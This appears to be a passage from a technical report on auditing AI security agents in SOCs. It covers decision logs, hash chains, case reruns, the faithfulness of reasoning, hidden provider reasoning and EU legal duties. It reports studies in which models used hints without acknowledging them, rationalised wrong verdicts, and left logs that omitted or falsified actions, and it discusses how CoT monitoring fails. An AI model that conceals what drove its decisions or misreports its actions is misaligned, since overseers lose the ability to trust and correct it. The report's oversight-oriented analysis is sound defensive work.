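| Ungrounded | The target was absent from the retrieved records | 0, checked afterwards |
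| Budget exhausted | The agent ran out of searches or time | 0 |

In the 13 trials with a block, the attacker never got beyond the first machine and stole no files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

Recording outcome classes helps because failures that cause the same damage can need different fixes. In one format failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The system ignored the earlier reports because the agent might have revised its conclusion, so the attack continued. Here, an engineer should fix the reporting step. In the one case where the agent decided not to act, the engineer should examine the evidence and the model's judgement. A log that recorded only "no block" would not distinguish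 these failures. The outcome also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 produced a valid block in all six of its trials, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in two of six.

A live grounding check would stop some errors that analysts now find themselves, such as the web address that the university's agent made up. It requires software that recognises the same machine under different names and addresses. But the check can't catch a misjudgement about a machine or address that really exists. The wrongful payroll block would pass all three checks, because the report was in order, the rules allowed the block and the address was in the records. In one PocketAgents trial, a compromised server sent both harmless monitoring data and the malware's messages to the same outside address, on different ports. The agent correctly blocked only the malicious connection, but a block on the harmless one would have been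 just as well grounded.

All 18 trials contained an attack, so they can't show how often the agents would block something harmless. Barbieri and colleagues also did not test prompt injection or tampered logs. They used one attack scenario and one prompt per agent, and did not compare the typed report with a free-form answer. The trials therefore show that the system can classify its own failures, but not that its checks improve the agents' decisions.

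### Auditing a decision not to act

People soon complain about a wrongful block, but nobody may notice a wrongly closed alert until the attacker does visible damage. The decision log for a closed alert therefore has to record where the agent looked, including the searches that found nothing.

Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA with five common agent designs on the ALERT-BENCH benchmark. Their records of each search help explain why the five designs missed so many attacks. The design based on the ReAct loop dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole set, so the agents would have done about as well by closing the same number of alerts at random.

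An empty search shows only that one query matched nothing, since the agent may have searched the wrong machine or too short a period. A failed search doesn't show even that. AIDA's log records successful, empty and failed searches as different types of entry, and under its instructions, an empty result counts as a gap in the evidence unless it supports a harmless explanation. AIDA made an average of 2.8 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.9 before escalating one. The ReAct design made more before escalating (1.2) than before closing (0.9).

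In AIDA, a second agent disputes the first agent's verdict before a judge decides. The judge overruled the first agent on 31 alerts, each time correctly dismissing an alert that the first agent had escalated. This cut false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not catch any attack that the first agent had wanted to dismiss, so the challenge step helped less with missed attacks than the overall results suggest.

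The low miss rate therefore came mainly from the first agent's investigation. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the first agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the agents' instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack, which may have improved the results. AIDA did nearly as well on a different attack scenario, catching 19 of 20. In the one it missed, the first agent searched for a web path that appeared only once in a long scan and found nothing but the original alert. The other two agents accepted that evidence.

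An auditor could have caught that error by asking what else a real attack would have left behind. If the agent had judged the payroll laptop clean, for example, the auditor might expect malware to cause unusual logins, new accounts or large uploads. The log should show that the agent searched for each of these on the right machine and over the right period. The auditor can run any missing searches while the SIEM still holds the data. If the agent attributed the activity to something harmless, such as a newly bought program, the log should point to the record that supports this.

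Some alerts never reach a decision. In 18 of the 36 trials that Barbieri and colleagues planned, the model's supplier rejected the request because a model name no longer worked or the model did not accept a setting. Excluding those runs made sense in an experiment about agents' decisions, but in a SOC the same fault would leave alerts unexamined, and the agent would have no decision to log. The software that receives alerts should therefore keep its own list of them, so that someone can find the ones without a verdict.

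### What a hash chain can prove

The people who run an agent may have reasons to change its log after a costly mistake, and so may an intruder. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, any change gives a different one, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same code. Each record's code also depends on the previous one:

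hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ),

where ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces before computing the code. Suppose somebody changes the blocked address in record 6. The record no longer matches h₆. If the person replaces h₆ as well, h₇ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering records in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

The last record in the chain has no such protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and a plain chain revealed edits and deletions at every position except the last. Somebody who controls the whole log can also recompute every code. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which uses a hash chain for robots' decisions, therefore has the system regularly sign the latest code or store it with a separate trusted service. The longer the interval between copies, the more recent history somebody could rewrite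 unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues store their copies on a public blockchain, which lets organisations check a log without first agreeing on whom to trust. For a SOC's internal audits, they consider it enough to keep a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite.

Even an intact hash chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent, and making the software write false records. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

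Logs can also have gaps when nobody has tampered with the software. Dai and colleagues ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log looked complete but omitted actions that the model had requested. The software had rejected these requests and recorded neither the requests nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

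Zhao proves that an agent's own records can never establish that it followed a rule every time. If an agent produces identical logs on two afternoons, but on one of them it also blocked something without recording it, nobody who has only the log can tell which afternoon it describes, however carefully they read it. One proven violation is enough to refute the claim that the agent always followed the rule, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have captured any violation.

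As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second log, written by separate software that monitors every message to and from the model and every program that runs. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. Of the three language models given only the agent's log, the one that best distinguished altered from unaltered records had detected about half of such changes, and panels of three people had detected 37%. The agents worked on short coding tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to a SOC.

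A SOC already has much of this second log, because its firewall, EDR software and account system keep their own records. An auditor should compare these records with the agent's log. A block that appears only in the agent's log may never have taken effect. A block that appears only in the firewall's log may be an action the agent failed to record, or the work of a person using the same account. The agent should therefore have an account that nobody else uses.

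Faulty software can also give the model a wrong search result and write the same result in the log, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Dai and colleagues changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the log received them. The record of messages to the model also contained the false results, and only the separate record of programs revealed them. In a SOC, the SIEM's own search history could serve as this separate record, provided it shows what each search returned.

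### Rerunning a case

A complete log also lets an auditor rerun a case with one input changed to investigate why the agent acted. To investigate the wrongful block, the auditor could restore the original prompt, rules and search results, add a note about the payroll supplier, and see whether the agent still blocks the server. If it doesn't, the missing note is a likely cause, and adding it is a promising fix.

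The auditor needs more than one run of each version, as testing guidance also recommends. Suppose the agent blocks the server in 70% of runs and the note makes no difference. If the auditor runs the case once without the note and once with it, there is a 21% chance that the agent will block the server only in the run without the note, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the note prevented the block. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore repeats each version many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. With 20 runs of each, a fall from 17 blocks without the note to 2 with it would be convincing evidence that the note had an effect.

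The same method can help find the step where an investigation went wrong. Shah's software keeps everything before a chosen step, has the model redo that step, and runs the case to its end. Rerunning an early step also reruns every later one, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial cases where Shah had planted the cause, but Shah has not shown that it works on real security incidents.

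Removing randomness from a model's responses is difficult. Most model software has a "temperature" setting, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. But *AgentReplay* (2026) explains that changes in the hardware, or in how many requests a server processes together, can alter the calculation slightly and change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) cites software that removes the effect of grouping requests, and warns that giving a model the same text may not recreate its exact internal state. A SOC that rents a model usually can't control these conditions. Shah found that a model on a local computer, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, repeated its answers exactly.

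The supplier may also withdraw the old model. Two model names in Barbieri and colleagues' experiment had stopped working, and the researchers recommend that others check the results from the saved records instead of running the agents again. A rerun on a newer model can test a proposed fix, but it can't establish why the old model acted as it did.

Rerunning the agent with a changed input may also lead it to make a search whose results are not in the log. Somebody must then run that search on stored data, which may have changed or expired. The rerun must also use replicas of any tools that change the network, or it could block the payroll server again. Shah's demonstrations used only such replicas.

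### What a full log costs

The basic records take little storage and time to write. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, each took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log, and added about 48 microseconds. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for software that checks each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record. At 512 bytes per record and 20 records per alert, a SOC with 4,330 alerts a day, the average in Crogl's survey, would need about 16 gigabytes a year.

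Saving everything the agent reads takes more space. AIDA processed about 34,000 tokens per alert. At roughly four bytes per token, the same SOC would store just over 200 gigabytes a year, which is still manageable. A second log adds to this. Dai and colleagues' second log needed at least 1.08 times the space of the agents' own records, and it actually took up 2.78 times the space because they kept every rewritten copy of some files.

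Privacy is the more serious problem. A full log of the payroll case would include the payroll officer's emails and the programs on the laptop, and a year of such logs would reveal a great deal about the staff. An intruder who read the logs could also learn which searches the agent makes and which activity it ignores.

One way to limit the harm is to store hashes in place of sensitive text, as Sharif's format does. A hash can confirm that a document is the one the agent read, but only if somebody still has the document. Hashing also protects short values poorly. For example, there are only about four billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. The software should combine each short value with secret random data before hashing it.

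Encryption keeps the text available to auditors. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own key, so an auditor investigating three events can receive three keys and read nothing else. The SOC erases a record by destroying its key, but the keys in each batch are derived from a shared batch key, so the record can still be decrypted if the batch key survives. *aiAuthZ* (2026) deletes the encrypted text but keeps the hashes and the decision, so the chain still passes verification. It also logs the deletion.

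Once the evidence is erased, an auditor can still confirm that the agent blocked an address at 14:13 but can't see what the agent had read or rerun the case. Within legal retention limits, a SOC should keep the evidence long enough for slow attacks to come to light. In Kutscher's figures, half of the espionage intrusions went unnoticed for more than 122 days, so a SOC that erased its evidence after 90 days would have lost the record of how its agent first dismissed many of them.

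## Whether the logged reasoning explains the action

An auditor can ask whether an agent's stated reasons are factually correct, whether they are consistent with the action it took, and whether they caused that action. An auditor can usually answer the first two questions from a good decision log, but the log alone can't establish the cause, because an agent can record a true reason that is consistent with its action when something else produced the decision.

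Suppose the EDR software had labelled the alert about the payroll officer's laptop "critical". The agent writes that an unsigned program is contacting a newly registered domain every 60 seconds, and it isolates the laptop. The evidence confirms these facts, and together they support isolation. An auditor then reruns three versions of the case 20 times each. The agent isolates the laptop in 18 runs of the original, in 17 when the program is signed and the domain is ten years old, and in 3 when only the label is changed, to "medium". The label drove the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned it. A SOC that accepted the stated reason might write a rule about new domains, and the agent would be just as likely as before to isolate any machine with a "critical" alert.

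### Errors in the reasoning and in the answer

Peng and colleagues describe the saved reasoning of CyberOps-Bots as an audit trail for experts. They also counted the errors in it over 1,000 decision steps. They included factual errors, where the text contradicted the network description given to the model, and format errors, such as an out-of-range value in a command. They repeated the count with parts of the system removed.

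| Version | Errors in reasoning | Errors in final answers | Healthy machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 8.90% | 0.71% | 89.72% |
| Without the ReAct loop | 8.52% | 8.52% | 83.95% |
| Without short-term memory | 10.03% | 1.64% | 81.04% |
| Without long-term memory | 8.91% | 0.71% | 69.08% |

For the complete system, these rates amount to about 89 errors in the reasoning and 7 in the final answers. If no step contained more than one error, at least about 80 steps had a sound answer but an error in the written reasoning. Some of those errors may have been harmless because later reasoning corrected them, which is how Peng and colleagues explain the low error rate in final answers. The count doesn't separate factual errors from format errors, so it is unclear how many of the 80 were false statements about the network.

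In the version without the ReAct loop, errors passed straight into the answers, so the loop evidently changes what the system does. This suggests that the reasoning as a whole influences the system's actions, but it doesn't show that any particular stated reason produced a particular action.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared models' explanations with known attacks. The models wrote an explanation before each verdict, and a language model scored how well it matched the true description of the attack. Average scores ranged from 3.79 out of 5 for classifying activity to 4.64 for spotting an intruder's movement between machines. Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations by hand and gave slightly higher scores. The study scored explanations only for activity that the models had correctly flagged, so the results don't cover the explanations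 behind wrong verdicts.

An explanation can be accurate about everything the model read and still miss the attack. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the model that triaged alerts saw at most 25 of the events behind each one. In 59 of 114 alerts, those events included one from an attack in the test. An alert could have more than 25 events behind it, so the model might never have received the decisive one. An auditor should therefore compare the stated reason with both the events the model saw and the alert's full evidence.

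### Reasons that fit the wrong verdict

A model can easily write a reason that agrees with its verdict even when the evidence supports a different one. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave language models the labels that four detectors had assigned to recorded network traffic, after making some detectors report the same false label. The models also received the result of an independent check that compared the traffic with known examples of each kind of attack.

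In one version of the system, the models adopted the false label 307 times. The check had pointed to the right answer every time, yet 88% of the written rationales cited it in support of the wrong one. In one rationale, the model cited the check as support for "benign" when it had favoured a denial-of-service attack. A fixed rule that used the same check never adopted a false label.

Such a rationale would seem consistent and well supported to a reader without the check's result, but a reader with the saved result can see the error at once. The misread messages in the CAGE 4 logs were errors of the same kind. Zhang changed the prompt to present the check's result as a plain statement and had the model repeat it in a separate field before giving its verdict. The models then adopted a false label only twice. Zhang made this change after seeing the failures and treats the improvement as a hypothesis.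 The models were also small (7 and 8 billion parameters). A separate field is still worth having because software can compare it with the record before the agent acts.

### How researchers test for faithfulness

Researchers test whether a model's reasoning is faithful to what produced its decision by changing something and seeing what happens, because they can't judge this from the text alone.

One method is to plant a hint. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. The researchers then ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a user's suggestion or an answer key in the question's metadata. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. The faithfulness rate is

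F = m / n,

where n is the number of switches to the hinted answer and m is the number of those in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The other method is to alter the reasoning. Researchers cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, and then have the model answer from the altered text. If cutting the text doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need the missing part. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, the answer depended at least partly on the text.

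*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models through their prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The bias changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning of Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

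In 2025, Anthropic ran the hint test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about the same study, reports that these rates were lower on harder exam questions, by a relative 44% for Claude and 32% for R1.

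### Results from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

The models were least likely to acknowledge a hint when it was their own earlier answer (35.5%) or a user's suggestion (53.9%). Similar hints can occur in a SOC, where an agent's earlier verdict often stays in its input and an analyst may type "probably the payroll updater" before the agent has finished. Auditors should look for these influences in the saved input, because the reasoning may well omit them.

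Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text, the long working they produce before answering, but in only about 28.6% of their answers. A log that keeps only the final explanation may therefore leave out the most revealing part.

The result also depends on how researchers score the text. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search rated 74.4% of them faithful, a keyword search combined with language-model judges rated 82.6%, and a single language model rated 69.7%. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, and a vendor that quotes a single figure should explain how it scored the text.

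In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026), Dhoot tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions they could already answer. An easy hint stated a wrong answer. A hard hint required a calculation to find that answer, such as converting letters to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by four. Dhoot measured how often models followed a hint without mentioning it, and compared this with how often they chose the same wrong answer without a hint.

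Easy hints raised this rate for every model, by 3 percentage points for two of them and by 38 for GPT-5.5. Hard hints raised it by at most 5 points, and the models that used them generally wrote out the calculation. Emmons and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 but tested only Gemini models. With 60 questions per model, the smallest increases could be due to chance, but the contrast between easy and hard hints is clear for models like GPT-5.5. Dhoot cautions that models may have ignored the hard hints for reasons unrelated to honesty, such as being unable to decode them. That explanation is less likely because, in a separate test, nearly every model could decode nearly every hint when allowed to reason.

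Dhoot's test and Anthropic's study made different things difficult, which is why this finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's lower rates on harder questions. A model facing a hard exam question can still copy an easy hint without working anything out. In Dhoot's test the hint itself was hard to use, so most models had to write out some of their work.

Models also differ in which tasks they need written working for. Most of the models Dhoot tested needed it to multiply long numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't. Models usually mentioned the hint even when they could have used it silently, and they left it out in at most 30% of cases for any combination of model and task in this part of the study. That is encouraging, but training could change this behavior, so an audit shouldn't assume that the next version of a model will behave the same way.

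### Tests on security verdicts

The hint tests used exam questions and puzzles, while *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested security verdicts. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified messages on industrial control networks as normal or critical. Each message had a few short fields, such as the type of command and the time since the previous message. In a second call, the model received its own verdict and copied out the fields that supported it. The researchers then changed the message and asked for a new verdict.

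| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The cited fields appear in the message | 100% |
| The verdict stays the same when only the cited fields remain | 95.64% |
| The verdict changes when the cited fields are removed | 73.15% |
| – for "critical" verdicts | 95.27% |
| – for "normal" verdicts | 44.19% |
| The verdict changes after one edit that the model predicted would change it | 23.43% |

Kong and colleagues found that every citation was grounded and that no explanation contradicted its verdict. Yet more than half of the "normal" verdicts stayed the same when the evidence cited for them was removed. A message with little left in it may still look normal, so this doesn't prove the citations were unfaithful, but it does make the reasons for a "normal" verdict hard to confirm by removing evidence. That matters because attacks are missed when the model wrongly judges them normal. The model was also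 poor at predicting which change would reverse its verdict, so an analyst should test such a prediction before accepting it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removing parts of the input is an unreliable test for language models, because a model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, or react to the oddness of an incomplete message. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, though, nearly all verdicts stayed the same when the researchers removed every field the model hadn't cited, so an incomplete message seldom changed the verdict by itself.

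The model in this experiment also chose its evidence after reaching a verdict, so the results concern its citations, not its earlier reasoning. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Zhang altered an agent's reasoning in the middle of an investigation, as it searched logs and isolated machines. The evidence on faithfulness is still indirect for such agents.

### How much weight the reasoning deserves

Researchers disagree about what the hint tests imply. Some argue against relying on reasoning text because an unfaithful account can look as convincing as a faithful one. The post on Anthropic's 2025 study concludes that monitoring this text is unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least on tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Even the best model in Young's study failed to acknowledge about one in ten of the hints that had changed its answer. An auditor explaining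 a single serious mistake can't tell whether the model's reasoning left out something that influenced it.

By contrast, Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A language model performs many calculations in parallel, so any readable account must leave some out, but what it includes may still describe real causes. In their experiments on multi-step questions, many of the accounts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when given more computation.

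Zhang's experiment provides a security example of a stated reason that matches a cause of the action. When models without the independent check adopted a false label, they cited the number of agreeing detectors in 95% of their rationales. That number did affect their decisions, since the models adopted the false label in 39% to 61% of cases when three of the four detectors reported it, but in no more than 11% when only one did.

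Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is less helpful in an audit than it might be, because the factor an account omits may be the one that needs fixing. In the laptop example, the reasoning might only be incomplete, but the SOC would still write the wrong rule. The logged reasoning can still help the auditor decide what to investigate. If the agent mentions the severity label, the auditor has a good reason to test it, but the auditor learns very little if the label isn't mentioned, because models often omit things that influenced them.

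Dhoot's results suggest that the logged reasoning is most informative when an agent has to combine several findings, such as login records from three machines, and probably least informative when one obvious cue could have settled the verdict. Telling the agent to list everything that influenced it is not a reliable fix. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2025) found that instructing models to report hints made them do so, but also led them to report hints that didn't exist.

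### When the provider hides the reasoning

A SOC that rents a model may be unable to read the model's full reasoning. No setting returns the raw reasoning of a Claude model, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. By default, newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 return an empty field with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer can't read. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy for GPT-5.5, with a summary available only on request.

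A SOC that leaves the default settings unchanged may therefore discover after an incident that its log contains no reasoning. If the SOC does request summaries, the auditor reads one model's summary of another model's reasoning. When the summary of the laptop case omits the severity label, the auditor can't tell whether the original reasoning omitted it too. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers have no original to compare them with. The same problem may affect Dhoot's result for GPT-5.5, since some of the hints that the model seemed to use without mentioning could have appeared in reasoning that OpenAI doesn't release.

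When the reasoning is hidden, customers also can't test its faithfulness by cutting it short or inserting a mistake to see whether the answer changes, because Anthropic requires them to send it back unchanged when a conversation continues. They can still change the evidence and rerun the case.

The log includes the reasons a ReAct agent writes between its actions. If the underlying model reasons out of sight before writing them, they may resemble the answers in Young's study, which acknowledged hints far less often than the thinking text did. The log should therefore label each passage as full reasoning, a provider's summary or a reason the agent wrote for its report. A SOC that needs the full text can run an open-weight model itself, as Peng and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, though it may have to accept a weaker model. Auditors could then test the full reasoning, which still might not reflect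 why the agent acted.

### Checking stated reasons against the record

In practice, auditors should treat each stated reason as a claim and look for the recorded query, result or action that would confirm it. An invented check of the laptop case might look like this:

| What the agent wrote | What the auditor checks | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| The program has no publisher's signature. | Result of the EDR query | Confirmed |
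| No other machine has contacted the server. | The SIEM query and its result | The query covered only the finance department. |
| The payroll officer installed the program from an emailed link. | Mail log and download history | The link arrived, but no record shows a download. |
| The laptop is now isolated. | The EDR software's own record | Confirmed at 14:16 |
| The unfamiliar server was the reason for isolating it. | Reruns with a familiar server | Unknown until somebody runs them |

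The claim about the emailed link is the easiest to miss because it links two real facts, the email and the program, in a way that nobody has confirmed. Software can find many such gaps if the agent has to attach a record number to every factual claim. A person still has to judge whether the record supports the claim, as Zhang's misquoted checks show. Reruns take more effort, so a SOC might reserve them for serious or recurring mistakes.

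The cause of an action is much easier to establish when ordinary software makes the decision. If a program closes a tunnelling alert because the alert meets every condition of a written rule, the rule is the reason. Zhang recommends using fixed rules wherever they are good enough and reserving the language model for cases where the tools disagree. Young describes a related method by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model turns a question into a short program that computes the answer. The program's steps produce the answer, but the model's reasons for choosing them remain open to question. The method also works only for problems that people can express as a program, which excludes many judgements about an intruder's intentions.

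Incident reports should reflect the same difference in evidence. A log can support the statement "The agent gave the unfamiliar server as its reason for isolating the laptop," but it takes reruns to support "The agent isolated the laptop because of the unfamiliar server."

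## What the law requires of oversight and logs

After a serious mistake, an organisation may have to report to a regulator as well as to its own managers. The most detailed rules are European. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most defensive agents. EU rules on personal data and cyber incidents apply whether or not an agent is high-risk. In the United States and allied countries, the documents that deal most directly with agents are only advisory.

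### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells a security agent is a provider, and the organisation whose SOC runs it is a deployer. An organisation that builds its own agent is usually both.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it "in a safe state". The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

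The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person could be in the loop or on the loop. Remote biometric identification is the only case in which the article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. The article also doesn't define "a safe state", which is a problem for security agents because an agent that stops halfway through a response may leave healthy machines isolated and the attacker still connected.

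Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields to log only for biometric identification. It doesn't mention prompts, approvals or a model's reasoning, so a log might comply and still lack much of what an auditor needs.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, sets the same minimum for providers. The words "under their control" matter when an agent runs on a rented model, because if the model's supplier returns only a summary of the reasoning, neither the agent's provider nor the SOC has the original to keep.

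Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers who have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities, and suspend its use. Suspending a security agent removes a defence, so a SOC needs a plan for working without it.

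### Whether a security agent is high-risk

According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes".

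A recital helps courts interpret a law but has no binding force of its own. The binding definition of a safety component is in the Act itself, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote it in July. The definition covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure or malfunction endangers them. A provider can avoid the first part by saying that its agent's purpose is to protect computers. The second part is harder to avoid, because an agent that disconnects the wrong machine at a power station could endanger people whatever its purpose.

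The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list a cybersecurity monitor for energy grids as an example of a system that is not high-risk. The monitor watches network traffic, alerts security staff, and runs independently of the systems that physically control the grid. An agent that only investigates and reports is very similar. An agent that can isolate the grid's control computers lacks the two features that seem to make the monitor safe, because it does more than alert staff and is not independent of the control systems.

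Two of the Commission's other examples differ only slightly. It treats software that finds anomalies in grid data as high-risk if the software supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns. But it describes similar software as having no direct safety function if an operator checks the anomalies and the software only adds information to the decision.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the draft guidelines count controlling or supervising another safety system as a safety function. An agent with authority over a plant's emergency shutdown network might fit that description, although the draft keeps the exclusion for systems used solely for cybersecurity. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, though national authorities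 will probably follow the Commission. For now, an agent that only gives advice is very likely outside the category, but it is unclear whether one that can act on industrial controls is too.

According to the German regulator's *High-risk AI systems*, AI is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws that require an outside body to assess it. These laws include the one on medical devices, so an agent built into a patient monitor could qualify. The Act also lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. An agent that scores employees as possible insider threats is much closer to that use than one that investigates malware.

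### When these duties begin

These oversight and logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product laws.

A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The regulation has no rule on whether a new version of the underlying language model counts as a significant change, even though it can alter an agent's behaviour.

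The amended Article 4 already requires every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the system's risk class, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The organisation doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A SOC could meet part of this duty by training analysts on the mistakes its own agent makes.

### Locking an employee's account

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

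If an agent disables the payroll officer's account without anyone's approval after a suspicious login, the decision is solely automated. An hour without email is probably not significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a lock might be if it lasts a week, makes an hourly worker miss a shift or leads directly to a suspension. The GDPR sets no time threshold, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the effect on the employee.

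If Article 22 does apply, the employer needs an exception. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the employee, authorised by law, or based on the employee's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis at work because employees can't easily refuse. A recital lists the security of a service among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but the employer still needs a law that does so. Where the exception is contract or consent, the employee can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. The lock notice should therefore include a phone number, since the employee can no longer send an email.

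Article 22 may still apply to a lock that an analyst approves only as a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that an automatically produced credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, clicking "approve" on every lock the agent proposes may not count as human involvement.

### How quickly a usable record must exist

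NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers hospitals, energy companies, cloud providers and many other organisations. EU countries apply it through their own laws, so the details vary. Article 23 requires these organisations to report significant incidents in stages. The last column of the table below shows what a SOC would need from its agent's log at each stage.

| Deadline | What the organisation reports | What the log has to supply |
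|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning, including whether it suspects a malicious act | What the agent did and why it suspected an attack |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact | Which machines and services the action affected, and for how long |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A full description, the likely root cause and the remedies | The evidence, instructions, model version and permissions in force |

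Reruns to test what caused the incident can wait for the final report, but the basic facts have to be readable within a day for the early warning. A log that only the vendor can decode, or that takes three days to retrieve from an archive, would be of little use for that warning.

NIS2's definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of data or services, so an agent that cuts off a healthy server can cause one even when there is no attacker. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

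### Advice from allied agencies and NIST

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies. It covers all kinds of AI agents and is stricter than many SOCs are in practice. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and isolating a server hardly counts as one.

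The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Agents should not take high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, without prior approval. In uncertain cases, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. That default suits an office assistant better than a security agent facing a live attack.

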